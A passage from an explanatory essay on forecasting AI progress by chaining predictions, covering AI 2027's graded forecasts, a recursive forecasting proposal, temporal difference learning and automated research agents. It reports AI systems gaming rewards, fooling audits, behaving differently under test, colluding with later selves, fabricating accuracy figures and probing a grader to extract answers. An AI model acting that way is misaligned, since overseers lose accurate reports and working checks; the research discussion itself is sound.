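*AI 2027* used the same method with more preparation. It drew on trend extrapolations, expert feedback and wargames, in which people act out how events might unfold, and says it was written without aiming for a particular ending. The team also discarded whole drafts and started again, a form of selection among complete chains that Kokotajlo's first scenario lacked.

The AI Futures Project, the writers' own organisation, has graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated in February that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, an event placed one year after the scenario's start would arrive about six months late, and one placed two years after the start would arrive about 13 months late. The error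 in the dates therefore grows as the scenario goes on, even if every event happens in the right order.

The estimate depends on how one combines the predictions. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, but nearly half of those predictions were about computing power. Later in the year, the project raised its overall estimate to about 75%.

By November, real progress had overtaken the scenario on one important measure, how much AI was accelerating research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. If that is right, AI was accelerating research by an amount that *AI 2027* had placed five months later. METR wouldn't be surprised by a rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and the earlier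 grading averaged different measures. Still, real progress had been slower than the scenario on most measures but was now ahead on the one that drives the rest of the story, so the scenario's error in pace hadn't simply grown the further ahead it predicted.

Unlike the scenario's early predictions, which were too fast, most other forecasts underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts, the general public and especially superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting world events) had expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies had mostly been slightly too optimistic. Writing in steps may have helped the *AI 2027* team take fast progress seriously, but they already expected it when they began.

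The length of the steps could affect the pace too. One reader of Kokotajlo's first scenario suggested that a writer might put about the same amount of change into every step, however long it is. Someone writing in two-year steps would then tell nearly the same story at half the speed of someone writing in one-year steps. The same could happen with a language model if the amount of change it put into the "next review" didn't depend much on the date in the heading. A team could check for this by running one chain in yearly steps and another in monthly steps, and comparing their predictions for the same date.

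## Correcting a chain with real outcomes

Real events showed which parts of Kokotajlo's scenarios were wrong, but only after he had finished writing them. A chain can also use real outcomes while it is still running. *Recursive forecasting*, a post by Arun that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in April 2026, proposes such a chain for questions that take a long time to resolve.

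### The election example

The post describes a hypothetical AI model in 2032 called Requiem, whose one-month forecasts are better than those of the best human forecasters. On August 7, its users ask who will win the presidential election on November 7. The answer looks more polished than Requiem's short-range forecasts but turns out worse, even on points that its record suggests it should have gotten right.

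The cause is Requiem's training, in which developers always gave it a reward soon after it answered. They could compare a one-month forecast with what happened, but for longer forecasts they had another model judge the answer immediately. Requiem therefore learned to make its long forecasts look good. Arun calls a model that cares only about its score in the near future a myopic fitness-seeker, and proposes giving it a series of questions that it can answer for a quick reward:

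1. On August 7, the model predicts what it will forecast on September 7 about its October 7 forecast.
2. On September 7, it predicts what it will forecast on October 7. The developers score the August answer against this one.
3. On October 7, it predicts the winner, and the developers score the September answer against that prediction.
4. On November 7, they score the October forecast against the result.

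Every answer now gets its score within about a month. In October, the model scores best by giving its honest estimate of the result. In September, it can infer this, so its best prediction of the October forecast is also its honest estimate of the result. The same applies in August. If the model could predict a mistake in its October forecast, it would score better in October by avoiding that mistake, provided it could also detect it then. Arun would explain this reasoning to the model.

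For an exact predictor, the nested August question has the same answer as the plain one. By the martingale property, a model that gives a candidate a 60% chance but predicts that it will give 70% in September should already give 70%.

Others have had similar ideas. A comment under *higher order forecasts*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that people forecasting an event in 2050 could instead predict next year's forecast of it. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) considers training a model's earlier forecasts on its later ones, but warns that this may not work if the later forecasts are too noisy.

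### Temporal difference learning

Arun's scheme closely resembles temporal difference learning, a method that trains each prediction on the one after it. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) illustrates it with a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, the method raises the forecast for days like Monday without waiting for Saturday.

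The update rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the current situation and s′ is the next one. V(s) is the model's estimate in the current situation, r is any reward that arrives between the two, γ is a discount on later rewards, and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction. In the election example, s is August 7 and s′ is September 7. Real events give no reward before the result, so r is 0, and later rewards are not discounted, so γ is 1. The rule then moves the August forecast a fraction α of the way towards the September forecast. At the last step, the target is the result, which is 1 if the candidate wins and 0 otherwise.

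Suppose the model gives a candidate a 60% chance in August, 70% in September and 55% in October, and the candidate wins. The table uses α = 0.1 and compares this rule with training every forecast directly on the result.

| Forecast | Target | Error in points | Forecast after the update | After training on the result instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August: 60% | 70% | +10 | 61% | 64% |
| September: 70% | 55% | −15 | 68.5% | 73% |
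| October: 55% | 100% | +45 | 59.5% | 59.5% |

The September forecast falls even though the candidate won, because by October the model had received evidence against a win. The three errors add up to 40 points, the gap between the August forecast and the result.

A good later forecast can be a better training target than the eventual outcome, because it reflects many earlier outcomes and a single outcome is partly luck. Sutton explains this with a board game. A player knows from experience that a certain position loses 90% of the time. A new position then leads to that bad position, but the player gets lucky and wins. Training on the result would teach the player to rate the new position as a sure win, whereas temporal difference learning would correctly teach the player to rate it as bad.

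However, real outcomes are slow to affect the early forecasts. In the simplest version of the method, the first election's result corrects only the October forecast. The second election carries that correction back to the September forecast, and the third carries it back to August. A language model that learns from many questions at once, and applies what it learns about one date to others, could correct the early forecasts sooner.

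Sutton also points out that the method has an advantage only if useful information arrives between the forecast and the outcome. Polls and events provide that information during an election campaign, but a simulated chain of research reviews adds only the model's own predictions between steps.

### Why the last forecast needs a real result

If the developers never scored the October forecast against the election, the model could forecast 90% for either candidate on every date with zero error. Any other number would work as well if the model repeated it. A predictor that is certain it wrote its own prompt has the same problem. Scoring the October forecast against the real result makes accurate forecasting the only good strategy, and this incentive extends back to August because each earlier forecast is scored against the next one.

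*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes training a model on scores of its reasoning rather than on outcomes. This avoids the wait for outcomes, but it works only as well as the scoring distinguishes sound reasoning from reasoning that merely looks sound. This kind of immediate judgement caused the trouble in the Requiem story.

### Errors that enter once and errors that repeat

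In a chain of reviews, every step can add an error and nothing removes it, but in recursive forecasting, some errors enter only once, however many steps there are. For example, if the model can't predict elections well, that weakness affects its estimate of the result, but passing the estimate through the earlier answers doesn't make it worse. Arun thinks the same is true of a model biased toward predicting happy outcomes.

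Other errors enter at every step. Suppose the model tends to give high numbers and predicts that its later answers will be high too. In September, it predicts an inflated October forecast and then inflates its own answer further. In August, it predicts that September answer and inflates it again.

How quickly this bias grows depends on the scoring rule. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. Arun considers a model that maximizes its expected score plus a bonus proportional to its answer, and notes that the bias compounds linearly with the Brier score and exponentially with the log score.

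A short calculation shows why. Let *q* be the value that the model expects its answer *p* to be scored against, and let *b* be the size of the bonus. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives

Brier score: *p* = *q* + *b*/2

log score: *p* = *q* + *b* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Each step adds the same amount to the forecast with the Brier score, whereas with the log score it multiplies the forecast by about the same factor while the forecast is small. The table shows the result when the true chance is 5%, *b* is 0.1 and no news arrives between steps.

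| Steps before the result | Forecast with the Brier score | Forecast with the log score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 20% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 55% | 13% |

The exponential bias is much smaller here. For a given *b*, the forecast can shift by at most *b*/4 per step under the log score, compared with *b*/2 under the Brier score. But the two scores have different scales, and a real model's bias might not weigh equally against both scores. The words "linear" and "exponential" are therefore a poor guide to which rule is safer.

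The developers can correct this bias by training on the scores. In the Brier example, every forecast is 5 points higher than the one that follows it, so training penalizes the bias at every step. A longer chain can accumulate more bias but also provides more corrections, and Arun leaves open which effect would be larger.

The choice of rule can also matter in ordinary training. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained versions of an open OpenAI model on 7,076 questions about real events, each with a different proper scoring rule. On new questions, the version trained with the Brier score had a slightly better Brier score than the version trained with the log score (0.1648 against 0.1653). The log version's probabilities matched actual frequencies more closely, with an average gap of 4.3 points instead of 5.7. Both had much better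 Brier scores than the model without this training (0.1861), so training on outcomes mattered much more than the choice of rule.

### Limits of the proposal

The post describes no experiments, but it discusses ways the method could fail. One danger is that somebody else gains control of the rewards. If the model predicts that AIs will take over before the question resolves, it may give the answer that those AIs would reward, and every earlier forecast would then have the same problem. Arun would therefore mostly limit the method to events that resolve well before any likely takeover. For questions about takeover itself, developers could ask about early warning signs, such as the first failures of measures to control AIs.

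Measurements of the outcome can also be misleading. Suppose developers ask a forecaster which auditing technique will be best at finding hidden flaws in AI models, then check its answer by testing each technique on models with flaws they planted themselves. The forecaster would score well by recommending whatever technique finds planted flaws, even if that technique would miss real ones.

Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict, both in this scheme and in a simulated chain. In Arun's example, several AI companies ask whether their competitors will remain cautious. The model predicts that they won't, so each company speeds up to avoid falling behind, and the prediction comes true. The problem could become much worse if the model also acts in the world between forecasts. Developers could use the model only for forecasting, but this would make it much less useful.

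Training a second model to produce favourable forecasts is even riskier. If developers reward an AI whenever the forecaster predicts that the AI will pass a future audit, the AI may learn to fool the audit. Arun also considers whether the forecaster could cooperate with its later selves to make rewards easier to earn, but thinks this would be hard for a model that only answers the same question repeatedly.

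The method also depends on the model believing that the scoring will happen. A model that thinks it is in a test may go back to writing whatever looks good. Arun suggests that developers build a record of keeping their promises to AIs, and thinks the method might work almost as well if the model expects a real score only some of the time. The method wouldn't help with a model that cares about something other than its score, such as pleasing the user.

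### The speed of the calendar

The users get the August forecast in August but can't make the last check until November. The forecast contains only what the model can work out in August. A team that used recursive forecasting to ask about lie-detection research in 2029 might get a better estimate of whether a detector will work by then, but it would not get the results of experiments that nobody has run.

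The team could instead replace each predicted review in its chain with the real one when it appears. The prompt would then contain only real documents with true dates. This would remove the mistakes in the model's earlier reviews, keep improbable research from piling up, and leave the model no text of its own to recognize. Using real outcomes can make the chain's forecasts more accurate, but the chain wouldn't reach 2029 until that year, when the real review would be available, so it couldn't give the team future research early.

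Developers can speed up the training by replaying recent events that happened after the model's training data ends. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 1,028 such events. For each event, the model made forecasts on several earlier dates, searching the news available on each. The outcomes were already known, so the researchers scored every forecast directly against the result and didn't need a chain. On new questions with two or more possible outcomes, the model's Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every outcome an equal chance would score 0.771. Training on several dates per event also worked better than training on one.

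A replay can only cover the time between the end of the training data and the present, which is too short to practise forecasts several years ahead. It can also give away answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a training question about who will win an election gives a clue about who won the primaries. Putting the questions in date order avoids this, but still isn't the same as forecasting further ahead.

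### Checking with experiments instead of dates

A computer can test some research ideas, such as a new way to prompt a model, the same day a step proposes them. *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) describes a chain built on such tests. Its AI "laboratory" is a group of language-model agents that read earlier work, plan an experiment, write and run the code, and write a paper. The laboratory uploads the paper to a shared server, where agents in later rounds can find it.

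The agents' task was to improve the accuracy of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on 500 mathematics problems. Across 40 papers, the best accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.2%. When the agents couldn't read their own earlier papers, progress mostly stopped after about ten papers, at 73.4% to 73.8%. Luck can easily shift a score on 500 problems by two points, and it probably helped the best of 40 attempts. But the agents without access to earlier papers had the same chances to get lucky, so most of the difference probably came from building on earlier work.

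Three laboratories sharing their papers reached a best accuracy of 79.8%, after 120 papers in total. They reached 76.2% after seven papers, while the single laboratory needed 23, but they cost about $280 instead of $92. The single laboratory's best method also improved results on tests in science and medicine. Schmidgall and Moor judge that the better discoveries had some novel elements but were mostly variations on existing techniques.

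False results could still enter the chain despite the experiments. When code failed, a repair program sometimes deleted the central part of the method or wrote code that printed realistic but random accuracy figures. Some papers reported results that no experiment had produced. Schmidgall and Moor checked the code and output by hand before reporting any accuracy.

In a larger example from September 2026, agents checked each other's work. In *Agora*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave 13 agents nearly 12 days to set the starting values of a small language model using 141 existing models, without training it on any text. The score measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. Random starting values score 3.39, and a conventionally trained model of similar size scores about 1.0. The agents posted 1,703 contributions, each linked to the ones it built on, and reached a score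 of 1.899. The winning method drew on a line of 145 contributions from 15 accounts. Agents also reported 165 checks of work by other accounts. None reported a failure, but the record would not show failed checks that nobody posted.

This long chain had a real measurement at almost every step, but the first 18 scored attempts, made in less than a day, produced about 98% of the improvement. The other 1,106 lowered the score by only about 0.03. By the sixth day, more than a third of all activity was on one group of similar ideas, so the researchers told eight of the agents to look at neglected ones. An agent soon found a new best method, but the gain was small.

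Ajith and colleagues simulated a year of papers without any experiments, and those papers also became repetitive. Checks can remove false results from a chain, but they don't make it explore. A single score may even draw every agent towards the current leader.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues had more success in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, where Claude agents worked on the AI alignment problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents that shared their findings reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents progressed faster when each started from a different research direction, because otherwise they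 soon converged on a few ideas.

The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. One was to change a single answer, resubmit, and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. The best method still worked on new mathematics and coding data. But when the researchers tried another of the top methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

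Real experiments also avoid the trouble with imported outputs, because a paper that agents wrote and dated today is what it appears to be. The predictor may still reasonably predict that more papers by AIs will follow.

### What can be checked at each step

How far past the present date a team can run a chain depends on how quickly someone can check its content. The table gives rough checking times for several kinds of content.

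| Content of a step | How to check it | Time needed | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mathematical proof | Run a proof-checking program | Minutes to hours | Whether the theorem is useful |
| A training method for a small model | Run it and measure the result | Hours to days | Cheating, or failure on larger models |
| A lie detector | Test it on statements with known answers | Hours to days | Kinds of lies that are not in the test |
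| A medical treatment | Run a trial | Months to years | Rare or delayed effects |
| An election forecast | Wait for the result | Until the election | Whether the forecast changed the result |
| A research agenda | Ask experts | Days to weeks | Mistakes that the experts share |

Checks are fastest in mathematics and computing, and other people can often repeat them. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes a research agent, provides a checking program with every published result so that anyone can test the result without the agent.

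Lie detection is harder to correct with real outcomes. A team could replace the invented experiments in its chain with real ones and test each proposed detector before moving on, but the tests would use lies that the researchers knew how to produce. A detector could pass all of them and still miss a model that lies for reasons of its own. A long chain would make this more likely, because repeatedly selecting detectors on those tests would favour ones that suit the tests.

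Questions without a clear score still depend on human judgement. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) separates systems with automatic scores from those whose papers need human reviewers. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which modifies its own code, selects new versions by their scores on programming tests. AI Scientist-v2 runs experiments and writes whole papers, and three of its manuscripts went through blind peer review, which is much slower than an automatic test.
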